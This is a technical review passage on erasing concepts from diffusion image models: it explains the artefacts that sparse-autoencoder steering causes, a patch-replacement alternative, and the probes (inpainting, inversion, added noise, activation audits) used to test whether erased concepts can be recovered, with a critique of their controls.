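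Cassano and colleagues compared activations before and after steering for four kinds of SAE: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE (a supervised design from research on language models) and Surkov and colleagues' SAE for SDXL Turbo. With a middle-sized multiplier, 27.6 percent of the individual values fell outside the original distribution for SAeUron, 28 percent for SAEmnesia, 18.8 percent for G-SAE and 83.7 percent for the SDXL Turbo SAE. The length of an activation vector is normally about 100, but after steering it sometimes reached 1,000.

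Their formula for SAeUron omits the sixth step, which adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If their code omitted it too, some of the shift would come from imperfect reconstruction rather than the multiplier. Imperfect reconstruction can't explain the results for G-SAE and SDXL Turbo, because steering there adds a direction to the original activation.

Image quality also fell. A vision-language model found artefacts (grey patches, empty areas or ghostly outlines) in 2 percent of the pictures from unedited Stable Diffusion and 57 percent of those from SAeUron. In a sample of 150 pictures, a majority of 18 annotators found artefacts in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's outputs, while the model found them in 39.5 percent.

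UnlearnCanvas's standard measures count a grey patch in place of a horse as a successful erasure, so a developer who chooses multipliers by these measures may pick ones that ruin the picture. FID doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either, since these papers compute it mainly on pictures of the concepts to be kept.

### Replacing patches instead of steering

Cassano and colleagues therefore use the features only to find the concept. Their method, patch embedding replacement (PER), marks every position where one of the concept's features is more active than its average, along with the neighbouring positions. It then overwrites each marked activation with the activation from a random unmarked position in the same picture:

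$$x'_{p} = \begin{cases} x_{q} & \text{if } p \text{ is marked, with } q \text{ a random unmarked position}\\ x_{p} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a horse stands in a field, the positions for the horse may now contain activations for grass or sky. The denoising network computed all of these activations in the same step, so none is extreme on its own, and there is no multiplier to tune. The arrangement may still be unusual, with a patch of sky in the middle of the grass, for example, but the later layers and steps seem able to smooth this out.

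The next table gives the results for erasing objects. Each comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, except the one for SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo has no figure for styles because nobody had fine-tuned it on the benchmark's styles.

| Method | Erased (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Styles kept (%) | Average (%) | Pictures with artefacts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 | 57.0 |
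| SAeUron with PER | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 84.35 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia with PER | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 93.45 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE with PER | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 95.33 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.92 | 85.55 | – | 49.74 | 61.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE with PER | 14.41 | 86.06 | – | 50.24 | 8.0 |

PER greatly reduces artefacts in all four cases. It erases slightly less often than steering with SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and most of its gain there comes from keeping styles, as expected if steering had been damaging whole pictures. People preferred PER's pictures to SAEmnesia's in 885 of the 927 judgments that favoured one of them, but rated both as bad in another 231.

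The SDXL Turbo results provide little evidence about erasure, because the object remained in about 86 percent of pictures with either method. This may be because Cassano and colleagues used the up.0.1 block, which Surkov and colleagues associate with colour and style, although up.0.0 has more influence on objects.

PER also depends on how well the features detect the concept. With SAeUron, artefacts fell from 98 to 3.9 percent in pictures with birds erased, but only from 56.9 to 52.9 percent for dogs, and they stayed at 31.4 percent for humans. Without the neighbouring positions, SAeUron with PER erased objects in just 49.12 percent of cases, so the features locate the core of an object but miss some of the network's information about it. PER does not consistently resist searches for prompts that bring objects back. After such a search, 28.3 percent of pictures still counted as erased for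 SAeUron with PER, compared with 34.2 percent without it.

Cassano and colleagues didn't include SAEParate, which reached almost the same average as G-SAE with PER. SAEParate also steers with negative multipliers, so its pictures could contain similar artefacts. Cleaner features might allow weaker multipliers, but the only way to find out is to measure SAEParate's artefact rate.

PER doesn't require an SAE. The dot product with a concept's direction, as in CASteer, also shows where Snoopy is about to appear, so it could mark the positions instead. If that worked equally well, the main reason to use SAE features for erasure would be that a single training run can find many concepts.

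### Training the correction into the weights

PER can be left out as easily as steering, and both add time to every image. Cywiński and Deja put SAeUron's added generation time at about 10 percent, but *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured 73.3 percent on SDXL Turbo.

Xiahou and colleagues use the SAE only during training. They pick the cross-attention block most closely associated with the concept, suppress the concept's features in the block's output, and decode the result. They then train the block's weights to produce this corrected output from the original input. On SDXL Turbo with one-step generation, the method's erasure success across four concepts averaged 36.34 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

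This replaces a removable intervention with a change to the weights, but the training targets still come from suppressing features. If a target lies outside the normal range of activations, the block may learn to produce the same artefacts. Xiahou and colleagues report that image quality remains good, which suggests that their corrections are mild enough to avoid this.

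## Recovering erased concepts from partial images, noise and altered trajectories

Xiahou and colleagues train a correction into the weights, so there is no hook to remove. To find out whether such a model can still draw the concept, experimenters need a probe, a test that does more than ask for it by name. Lu and colleagues built four probes that don't search for a new prompt and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three painters' styles. The probes give the erased model part of a picture, a half-finished latent, extra noise, or guidance from a classifier.

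This help could itself bring the concept back. If a model completes a church whose walls and steeple are already in the picture, the probe has supplied much of the church. It is therefore important to know what a model that never learned the concept would do with the same help.

### Filling a hole in a picture

For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues generated images of each concept with the original model at 512 by 512 pixels. They covered the central 225 by 225 pixels of each image, about 19 percent of its area, and had each erased model fill in the gap.

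When the original model filled the hole, the classifier recognised the object in 77.7 percent of pictures. The rates for the erased models ranged from 61.7 percent for gradient ascent to 69.1 percent for UCE and ESD-x. These rates may overstate how much the erased models recovered, because the classifier judged the whole picture and the original model had drawn 81 percent of it. A garbage truck with a smudge in the middle is usually still recognisable. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the classifier recognises the object with the hole left empty. If it did so in 60 percent of pictures, the erased models would have added only 2 to 9 percentage points.

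CLIP scores for the filled square alone are more informative. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. But a model can continue a stone wall or a pattern of brushstrokes from the edges of the hole without having learned what a church or a Van Gogh looks like. In one example, the Task Vector model filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, while STEREO and gradient ascent produced little that made sense. That painting is so widely reproduced that the model may have memorized it, so the example is weak evidence about Van Gogh's style in general.

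### Finishing what the original model began

In one test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 steps of generating a picture, and the erased model finishes it. Lu and colleagues took this test from *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024), by Sen Sharma and other researchers. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased object, compared with 78.0 percent for the original model.

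| Method | Erased model alone (%) | After 5 original steps (%) | After 10 original steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

A partly denoised latent already carries some of the concept, because even five steps can be enough to fix the large shapes. But the latent doesn't determine the result alone. All the erased models started from the original model's latents, yet the model erased with UCE turned 42.7 percent of them into the object, and the one erased with gradient ascent only 1.1 percent. The remaining 45 steps must therefore contribute something that UCE leaves in place and gradient ascent disrupts.

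That something may be knowledge of the object or the general ability to turn a rough outline into a clear picture. Gradient ascent damages this ability too. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the classifier recognised unrelated objects in 52 percent of pictures generated after gradient ascent, compared with 75 percent after UCE. Gradient ascent also trains the network to do badly on noisy latents of the concept, which are the inputs this probe uses.

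Five more steps from the original model raised recovery by 19 points for UCE and 17 for ESD-x, but by only 4 for ESD-u. This fits the fact that UCE and ESD-x edit only cross-attention and leave the layers that develop an existing shape unchanged, while ESD-u changes those layers. Recovery rose by 18 points for STEREO, so it seems to be much better at preventing an object from starting to form than at stopping one that has already started.

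A useful control would be to have the original model finish the same latents with a neutral prompt. If it drew the object in 40 percent of cases without the name, UCE's 42.7 percent would be consistent with a model that had lost only its response to the name. A model trained on a dataset without the object would provide the opposite comparison, because it could draw the object only from the latent and what it had learned from other images.

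### Adding noise during sampling

The usual sampler for these models is deterministic, which means that the starting noise and the prompt fix the whole picture. The noise probe adds fresh random noise after every step:

$$\tilde z_{t-1} = (\tilde z_t - \alpha\,\epsilon_D) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

The part in brackets is the normal denoising step, $\epsilon$ is the new noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. Lu and colleagues reason that if an edit only diverts the denoising process from its usual path, the added noise may sometimes return it to a region from which the network generates the concept.

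This probe has an important advantage over the other three, because random noise contains no picture of a church. For each prompt, the experimenters made 24 pictures with different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the concept. Choosing one picture of 24 adds less than five bits of information, far too little to describe a church. If the chosen picture shows a church, the model must have supplied nearly all the information needed to draw it.

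But keeping the best of 24 pictures makes success more likely even without extra noise. If a model draws the object in a fraction $p$ of ordinary pictures, at least one of 24 independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{24}$. The third column of the next table applies this formula to the ordinary success rates. The result is an upper limit, because success rates differ between prompts and CLIP doesn't always pick a picture that the classifier would accept.

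| Method | One ordinary picture (%) | Upper limit for 24 ordinary pictures (%) | Noise probe, best of 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 66 | 21.9 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 62 | 13.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 59 | 30.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 41 | 11.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 21 | 27.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 13 | 2.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 0 | 1.1 |

For five of the seven methods, 24 ordinary attempts could in principle have done better than the noise probe. The probe's result for ESD-u exceeds the most that 24 attempts could achieve at the ordinary rate of 1.0 percent, but that rate has a reported spread of 0.7 points, which is enough to account for the difference. STEREO's 1.1 percent is too small to matter. These figures therefore show that the edited models can still sometimes draw the object, as the ordinary success rates had already shown for most of them, but not that extra noise reveals anything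 repeated sampling would miss.

Lu and colleagues also compare the probe with two standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise. With one, the classifier recognised the concept in 13.8 percent of pictures for ESD-u, 20.6 percent for ESD-x and 18.3 percent for UCE. The other gave almost the same results. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures, like the probe's, are based on the best of 24 pictures or on single pictures. If they are based on the best of 24, the probe's extra noise adds 14, 10 and 4 points. If they are based on single pictures, ordinary randomness already produces most of the effect, and the comparison favours the probe.

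(The same comparison gives the noise probe CLIP scores of 28.0, 30.6 and 30.7, which are higher than in the main results. They match the main results for a different test, a search for text embeddings, so someone may have copied the wrong row.)

The paper also sketches a proof that added noise makes the probability of recovery greater than zero. The proof assumes that the erased model retains weak signals of the concept, so it can't be evidence that those signals remain. The result is also very weak, since random noise could in theory push a run towards almost any picture.

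### Steering with a classifier

The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a probe that uses classifier guidance. According to the project page, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on noisy latents to estimate the probability that a latent contains the concept. At each step, they move the latent in the direction that raises this probability, by an amount that depends on a strength setting and the current noise level.

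They report that this brought back traces of concepts even in models that had withstood other probes. The objection about outside help is most serious for this probe, because the classifier learned from examples of the concept and corrects all 16,384 numbers of the latent at every step. Over a full run, it can supply a great deal of information about what a church looks like.

The denoising network still has to turn these corrections into a plausible picture. A classifier alone often responds to patterns that mean nothing to people, so a coherent church is some evidence that the network contributed. How much it contributed depends on the strength of the guidance. If the original model with an empty prompt needs a weak push from the classifier to draw a church and the erased model needs one ten times as strong, the edit has made churches much less accessible, even though both models end up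 drawing one. Zhu's estimate of the smallest total push that restores a concept would be a suitable measure of this.

### Finding the right starting noise

Researchers can also run deterministic sampling approximately backwards, from a picture to starting noise. This process, called inversion, lets them look for starting noise from which an erased model reproduces a given picture of the concept. If such noise exists, the model can produce that picture without anyone having to find a prompt that gets past the edit.

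*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this way. It gave the model the pictures' captions during inversion, so the test still involved text. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an empty prompt and tested twelve methods on the same model, each on the concepts it was designed for. Both papers used pictures generated by the original model. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in the reproduced pictures, as a range across erasure methods.

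| Concept | Rusanovsky and colleagues, erased models (%) | Rusanovsky and colleagues, original model (%) | Xiang and colleagues, erased models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96 | 96 | 78–94 |
| Parachute | 94–98 | 96 | 80–94 |
| Garbage truck | 80–86 | 82 | 66–90 |
| Tench | 76–78 | 78 | 64–82 |
| Van Gogh's style | 88 | 88 | 46–74 |

STEREO had the lowest or nearly the lowest rate for every concept in the last column, but even its rates are far higher than those of prompt searches. After STEREO erased churches, the best of five prompt searches recovered them in 10 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for inversion. No prompt search recovered Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or Adam Lambert from STEREO models, but inversion did so in 94, 46 and 64 percent of cases.

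Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *M-ErasureBench* for ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, the erased object appeared in 26.5 percent of pictures for ESD, 18.5 percent for UCE and 15.0 percent for Receler, a method that trains against hostile prompts. With inversion and an empty prompt, it appeared in 93 to 95 percent for all three. Naming the object in the prompt lowered recovery, possibly because the name triggers the edit, but recovery stayed above 50 percent.

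They also gave the erased models starting noise found with the original model. The object reappeared in 95.2 percent of pictures for UCE, 79.0 percent for Receler and 57.3 percent for ESD. For UCE, this noise worked as well as noise found with the edited model, which suggests that the edit hardly changes what the network does without a prompt.

The result is unsurprising for edits that change only how the model processes the prompt. If only the text encoder is edited, as with TEA, the model should reproduce a church with an empty prompt about as well as the original.

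### Can the starting noise contain the picture?

The starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture. That is enough to specify the whole picture, so a successful reproduction may reveal more about the noise than about the model.

Xiang and colleagues tested this possibility with a U-Net whose weights were random. Although this network had learned nothing, both standard inversion and an earlier version of their own method reproduced recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift with it. A reproduction alone is therefore not evidence that a model has retained a concept.

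As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a network always predicts zero noise. Running the sampler backwards then only shrinks the latent at each step, and after 50 steps the supposed noise is a copy of the picture at about 8 percent of its original strength. Running the sampler forwards enlarges the copy back into the original picture, with no contribution from the network.

A shrunken picture is much weaker than real noise, and this makes it possible to detect the trick. For a real mixture of picture and noise, the squared length of the latent should be close to

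$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $D$ is 16,384 and $\|z_0\|^2$ is the squared length of the clean latent. *TINA+* penalises a latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below this value. Suppose $\|z_0\|^2$ is 12,000 and the share of signal $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.3. The expected squared length is then about 15,070 and the standard deviation about 162, so the penalty begins roughly 11 percent below the expected value. With the zero-noise network, the squared length would be only 3,600.

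With this penalty, the random network no longer produced recognisable faces in the three examples that Xiang and colleagues show, and an identity detector rejected all of them. The penalty had almost no effect on the trained original model, because its latents already had plausible lengths. Earlier inversion studies lacked this valuable control.

But the control rules out only networks that can't remove noise. A network may be good at removing noise in general without having learned about churches. If the latent contains a faint church under real noise, such a network might well remove the noise using what it learned from castles, barns and towers. Again, a comparison with a model trained without churches would settle this, but none of these studies includes one.

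An experiment by Rusanovsky and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a model might do. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the scrambled picture with a model from which the church concept had been erased. The model had presumably never learned from pictures like this, and it reproduced the picture poorly, with a squared error more than ten times as large as for the intact church. When they put the squares back in order, a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a church was about 0.0001, compared with 0.99 for the original. However, the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only about 10 percent.

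This shows that inversion works better on some images than others, but not that the model needs knowledge of churches, because a scrambled picture is far stranger than a type of building that is new to the model.

### How likely is the right noise?

Rusanovsky and colleagues have a second argument, which concerns probability. They say that a model has forgotten a concept if no likely starting noise leads to it, and they find that the noise for erased concepts is about as likely as the noise for ordinary photographs. Their measure is

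$$\text{NLL}(z) = \tfrac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$$

where $k$ is 16,384 and a lower value means a more likely $z$. Random noise has an average value of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The noise they found for the intact church had a value of 23,050, which is slightly more than two standard deviations below the average. The noise for the scrambled church had a value of 23,890, about seven above it.

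They measure how far the values for erased concepts lie from those for random noise, and compare this with the same distance for ordinary photographs. For churches, the ratio of the two distances was 2.1 in the original model and between 1.8 and 2.2 in the erased models, so by this measure erasure changed very little.

The formula depends only on the length of $z$, like the penalty in *TINA+*. Noise of normal length can still contain a faint picture. Even if the noise contains no picture, the likelihood of one starting point isn't the probability that random sampling will produce the concept.

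Suppose the starting noise were a single number, and a model drew churches only when that number was between 0.500 and 0.501. Numbers in this range are about as likely as those just outside it, so the measure would look normal, yet the model would draw a church in only about 0.035 percent of random runs. An edit that reduced the width of the range from 0.1 to 0.001 would make churches roughly a hundred times rarer without affecting the measure.

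They also found that many different starting points lead to the same picture. For each target picture, they began from ten or more unrelated photographs and got noise vectors that were far apart, so blocking starting points one by one would be impractical. But the variety comes partly from the decoder that turns latents into pixels, because the procedure first searches for different latents that decode to the same picture. The erasure methods don't change the decoder, and the original model has just as many of these starting points.

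Weng and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the latent carries the object. At step 11, their add-on IRECE puts fresh noise in the positions where the object is forming. In the empty-prompt test, this reduced recovery from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD and from 94.9 to 54.4 percent for UCE. This doesn't show that the models couldn't draw the object again, because an empty prompt gives them no particular reason to do so.

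### A model that doesn't reproduce the concept

If the starting noise supplied everything, inversion should succeed on any model that can draw good pictures. An erasure method from the same research group as *TINA+* provides a counterexample. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISUALERASE*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of pictures, one in Van Gogh's style and one realistic version of the same scene. For a noisy latent $z_t$ of the first picture, the network has to predict

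$$\epsilon^{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $z^{\text{ref}}$ is the clean latent of the realistic version. With this prediction, denoising leads to the realistic picture, as if the style were part of the noise. Half of the training signal comes from the caption and half from the empty prompt, and another loss preserves the network's behaviour on the realistic pictures.

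The *TINA+* probe recovered Van Gogh's style in 76 percent of cases from the original model, in 46 to 74 percent from models edited with eight earlier erasure methods, and in none from the model edited with VisualErase. The VisualErase model still drew ordinary pictures well. On COCO captions, its FID was 14.7 (14.0 for the original model) and its CLIP score was 26.5 (26.6 for the original). General damage therefore can't explain the probe's failure here, as it could for gradient ascent. The probe's results depend on the network, and the earlier methods must have left something in place that VisualErase changes.

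Further experiments point to self-attention as the source of the recovered style. When the researchers trained only with captions, the probe still recovered the style in 66 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent when they trained only with the empty prompt. Training only the cross-attention key and value matrices, which UCE edits, left recovery at 46 percent, while training only self-attention reduced it to zero. The car example in the ESD paper also pointed to self-attention.

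But zero recovery doesn't prove that VisualErase has removed the style. To turn a noisy Van Gogh into a realistic scene, the network has to detect his style in the latent, so some representation of it probably remains. The training also targets almost exactly what the probe measures, which is how the network handles a latent of a Van Gogh picture without a prompt. A different probe might still succeed, as inversion did against STEREO where prompt searches had failed.

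The choice of detector can also greatly change the measured recovery rate. With NudeNet, Xiang and colleagues found that *TINA+* recovered nudity from eight erased models in 92 percent of cases on average. In the VisualErase paper, they replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model because it often flagged censored or harmless pictures. With the new detector, the rates for the same eight methods were about half as high, between 39 and 47.5 percent. The original model's rate was 42.4 percent, so these methods still appear to leave recovery about where it was before erasure.

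Most of these inversion tests also check whether the erased model can reproduce one particular picture. Reproducing a given church is much easier than drawing new ones, so a model that passes may only be good at restoring the picture it was given. A stricter test would keep only the rough layout from the starting noise, replace the rest with fresh noise, and check whether the erased model draws churches that differ from the target and from one another.

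## What remains in the activations and attention maps of erased models

Inversion tests use only an erased model's finished pictures, so they don't show which part of the network produced the recovered church. To look inside the model, researchers can train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the prompt was for a cat. They can also compare the erased model's activations, attention maps or noise predictions with the original model's, or change the activations while the erased model runs and see whether cats come back. Only this last method can show that the model is still able to draw cats, though the change itself may supply part of the cat.

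### Reading the concept from activations

If a classifier can tell cat prompts from dog prompts by a layer's activations, the layer carries information that differs between them, but that information may not be about cats. Suppose an edit makes the model process "cat" as it would "animal". A classifier trained on the erased model's activations can learn to tell generic animals from dogs, and its success would look like evidence that the concept of cats survived. To avoid this, researchers have to train the classifier on the original model's activations and then apply it to those of the erased model.

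Shi and colleagues did something similar in their audit of Stable Diffusion 1.4, training sparse autoencoders on the original model and using single features as detectors. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random case with the concept scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The selected features averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.55 in the erased models. But Shi and colleagues had selected features whose response weakened after the edit, so a lower score was expected. The erased models were also generating something else, and a cat feature should respond weakly when the image contains no cat.

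A concept may remain in a model even when a classifier can't detect it in the activations. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, points out that a concept can be almost unreadable to a linear classifier and still affect the output. The network may encode the concept in a non-linear way, spread it over other units or have already used it. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for cats and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for dogs. No straight line separates cats from dogs, but a later layer can tell them apart by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for cats and −1 for dogs.

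### Comparing the erased model with the original

Shi and colleagues ran a further test on cats erased with UCE to find out whether the cat features responded weakly only because the erased model was drawing something else. They gave the original and erased models the same latents, timesteps and prompt vectors, taken from runs of the original. The selected features typically kept only 3 to 13 percent of their original response to cats, depending on the layer. So the edit itself had weakened them, even where a cat was forming in the latent, which suggests that these features respond mainly to the word. However, which features an edit appears to suppress depends a lot on the method of measurement, since only 8 of the 30 features that weakened most in the separate runs were also among the 30 that weakened most with matched inputs.

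A large difference between two models doesn't show that one of them has lost anything. Steering with $b$ = 2, for example, reflects activations to values far from the originals, but applying the same reflection again restores them. Close agreement is more informative, because two models that make the same predictions from the same latents throughout a run produce the same image. But this holds only for the latents and prompts that someone has compared.

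Attention maps, which show where each word acts in the image, are also easy to misread. They depend on the queries and keys but not on the values. SPEED, one of the six erasure methods in the audit, changes only value matrices, so the first edited layer produces exactly the same map as before when given the same latent and prompt. The map may still highlight where the cat would go, even though the value passed there no longer describes a cat. UCE and MACE also change the keys, so their maps can change. If a map no longer highlights a spot for "cat", the word has stopped acting there, but the self-attention layers could still develop a cat at that spot.

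Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared noise predictions. They used an ESD edit of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that targets nudity, and studied the target word together with four related words. All their distances start from pure noise, $z_T$:

$$d_0 = \|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T, c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T, c_j)\|_2^2$$

$$d_1 = \|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T, c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T, c_j)\|_2^2$$

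$$d_2 = \|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T, c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_T, c_j')\|_2^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the original model, $\theta$ is the erased model, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are two of the words, and $c_j'$ is an adversarial prompt that software found while trying to bring the concept back. So $d_0$ compares two words in the original model, $d_1$ compares the erased model with the original, and $d_2$ compares an ordinary prompt with an adversarial one in the erased model.

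In the original model, one of the four related words gave nearly the same prediction as the target word, while the other three gave quite different ones. After the edit, $d_1$ was larger for the target word and that related word but had changed little for the other three. So an edit trained on one word may leave the model's response to other words for the same thing almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues also give a lower limit on how far a successful edit must move the prediction for the concept $c$:

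$$\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T, c)\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \big(\sqrt{\Delta} - \sqrt{\delta}\big)^2$$

$\Delta$ is the squared distance between the original model's prediction for the concept and the training target, and $\delta$ is the error that remains after training. If $\Delta$ is 9 and $\delta$ is 1, the prediction must have moved by a squared distance of at least 4. Strictly, this bound requires a small error at the first sampling step, but the stated condition only limits the average over all steps. The bound also applies to an edit that merely redirects a word, so meeting it doesn't show whether the model can still draw the concept.

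The distance $d_2$ stayed small after the ESD edit, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of weakness. But hostile prompts succeeded in 76 percent of cases and ordinary ones in 20 percent. If both kinds of prompt start from similar first predictions, most of the difference in their results must arise at later steps. The distance did track robustness in one comparison. When Li and colleagues replaced the target word in ESD's training with a learned embedding meant to represent the whole group of words, $d_2$ rose for all five and the success rate of hostile prompts fell to 26 percent. They conclude that the edit effectively removed the information, but this is too strong because hostile prompts still succeed in about a quarter of cases.

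### Putting the weakened activations back

Shi and colleagues go further than comparison. Their audit, SAE-Audit, tests whether an erased model draws the concept again when someone supplies the activations that the edit weakened. It covers 13 concepts and six erasure methods, and works as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a city sidewalk. Each concept has 20 pairs in five kinds of scene, and each pair runs from ten starting noises.
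2. Keep a case only if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt and not for the dog prompt, and the erased model no longer draws the cat.
3. Choose the three blocks of the U-Net, out of 38, where the original model's activations respond most clearly to the concept.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder for each block on the original model's activations only, and use it to describe both models.
5. Select the ten features per block that best combine a strong response to cats in the original model with a weak one in the erased model.
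6. Combine these features into one direction per block and add it to the erased model's activations at every position and step.

The score in the fifth step is

$$A(1-R), \qquad A = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s}, \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}$$

where $\mu_N$ is the average difference between a feature's response to cat prompts and to dog prompts in the original model, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_E$ is the average difference in the erased model. $R$ can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose $s$ is 1 for two features. If $\mu_N$ is 2 and $\mu_E$ is 0.2, the score is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If $\mu_N$ is 3 and $\mu_E$ is 2.7, the score is only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, because the edit left that feature almost intact.

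To build the added direction, the audit sets each selected feature to its $\mu_N$ value and multiplies the whole by a strength $\alpha$. It uses three kinds of scene to find the features, a fourth to choose $\alpha$, and a fifth to test the result. For comparison, it also assigns the same values to randomly chosen features and adds them at the same strength.

In the second step, the erased model still drew the concept in about a fifth of all cases when the prompt asked for it by name. This left too few usable cases for 11 of the 78 combinations of concept and method, seven of them with SPEED. Ten of these appear as dashes in the next table, and the eleventh involves nudity, which the table leaves out. The figures show the percentage of cases in which a detector found the concept after the intervention. Without the intervention, the rate was practically zero.

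| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 | 79 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 80 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 69 | 18 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 |
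| Kirchner | 89 | 5 | 0 | 6 | – | 6 | 15 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |
| ASICS logo | 78 | 9 | 0 | 27 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Stormtrooper | 100 | 78 | 50 | 35 | – | 31 | – |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 |

Random features brought cats back in 0 percent of pictures for ESD-x and UCE. Across the table, the rate at which they brought a concept back exceeded 10 percent only for Seurat (14 percent) and bicycles (44 percent), both with SDErasure.

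Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if its rate is at least 20 points above the random control and the detector scores are significantly higher. By this rule, the intervention recovered objects in 21 of 23 combinations, styles in 5 of 19, and characters and logos in 9 of 20. (It also recovered nudity in all five.)

These results are more favourable than a single planned test would have given, because the table shows the better of two rules for choosing blocks in each combination. One rule divides the average response to the concept by its variation, and the other divides it by the usual size of the activations. The first recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations, the second in 37, and at least one of them in 40. For Seurat after ESD-x, one rule gave 0 percent and the other 94. For cats after SDErasure, one gave 81 percent and the other 6. A failure to bring a concept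 back may therefore only mean that the direction went into the wrong blocks. Shi and colleagues also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they describe the whole comparison as exploratory.

### Whole objects, parts and textures

A detector can find a bicycle in a picture that no one would accept as an answer to the prompt. All the test scenes for bicycles included a person. A detector found the person in 99 to 100 percent of the pictures from the original and erased models, but in only 1 percent after the intervention that scored 100 percent for bicycles. Repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture and left no room for the person. Some failed attempts with cats show fur across the whole picture, or one eye and a nose at the edge.

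Seurat's high detection rates mostly reflect his use of dots. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the style detector's labels, his rate fell from 94 to 19 percent for ESD-x and from 78 to 22 percent for UCE. The detector still labeled most of the original model's Seurat pictures as his.

The timing of the effect supports this. With ESD-x, adding the direction only in the second half of the steps brought back Seurat's style in 88 percent of pictures, compared with 6 percent for the first half. The blocks were in the upward part of the U-Net, so the direction probably added dots to a picture whose layout was already set. In most other combinations, the first half mattered more. On average, the recovery rate was 19 percent when the direction was added only in the first half, 9 percent when it was added only in the second, and 24 percent when it was added throughout.

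### How much of the cat comes from the direction

The direction comes from the original model, so it already contains information about cats. In an early version of the audit, Shi and colleagues added the cat direction to an ESD-x model while prompting it for a dog. The detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 for random features. The direction thus works much like the word "cat" and can override the prompt.

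But a pattern that prompts the model to draw a cat contains much less information than a picture of one. The added pattern is the same at every position, so it can't specify where the ears or legs go. A half-finished latent, which Lu and colleagues gave their erased models, does contain an outline. The pattern also produces a cat only if later weights have learned to respond to it that way. When a recognisable cat appears in a sensible place, those weights have probably supplied its shape.

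This is hardly surprising for UCE, which changes only the key and value matrices. The results for ESD-u are more informative because it changes the other layers. Trucks came back in 79 percent of pictures and usually fitted the scene, but cats came back in only 10 percent and fire hydrants in 18 percent. The same method may therefore leave one object easy to recover and disrupt another, although other blocks or directions might have worked better for cats.

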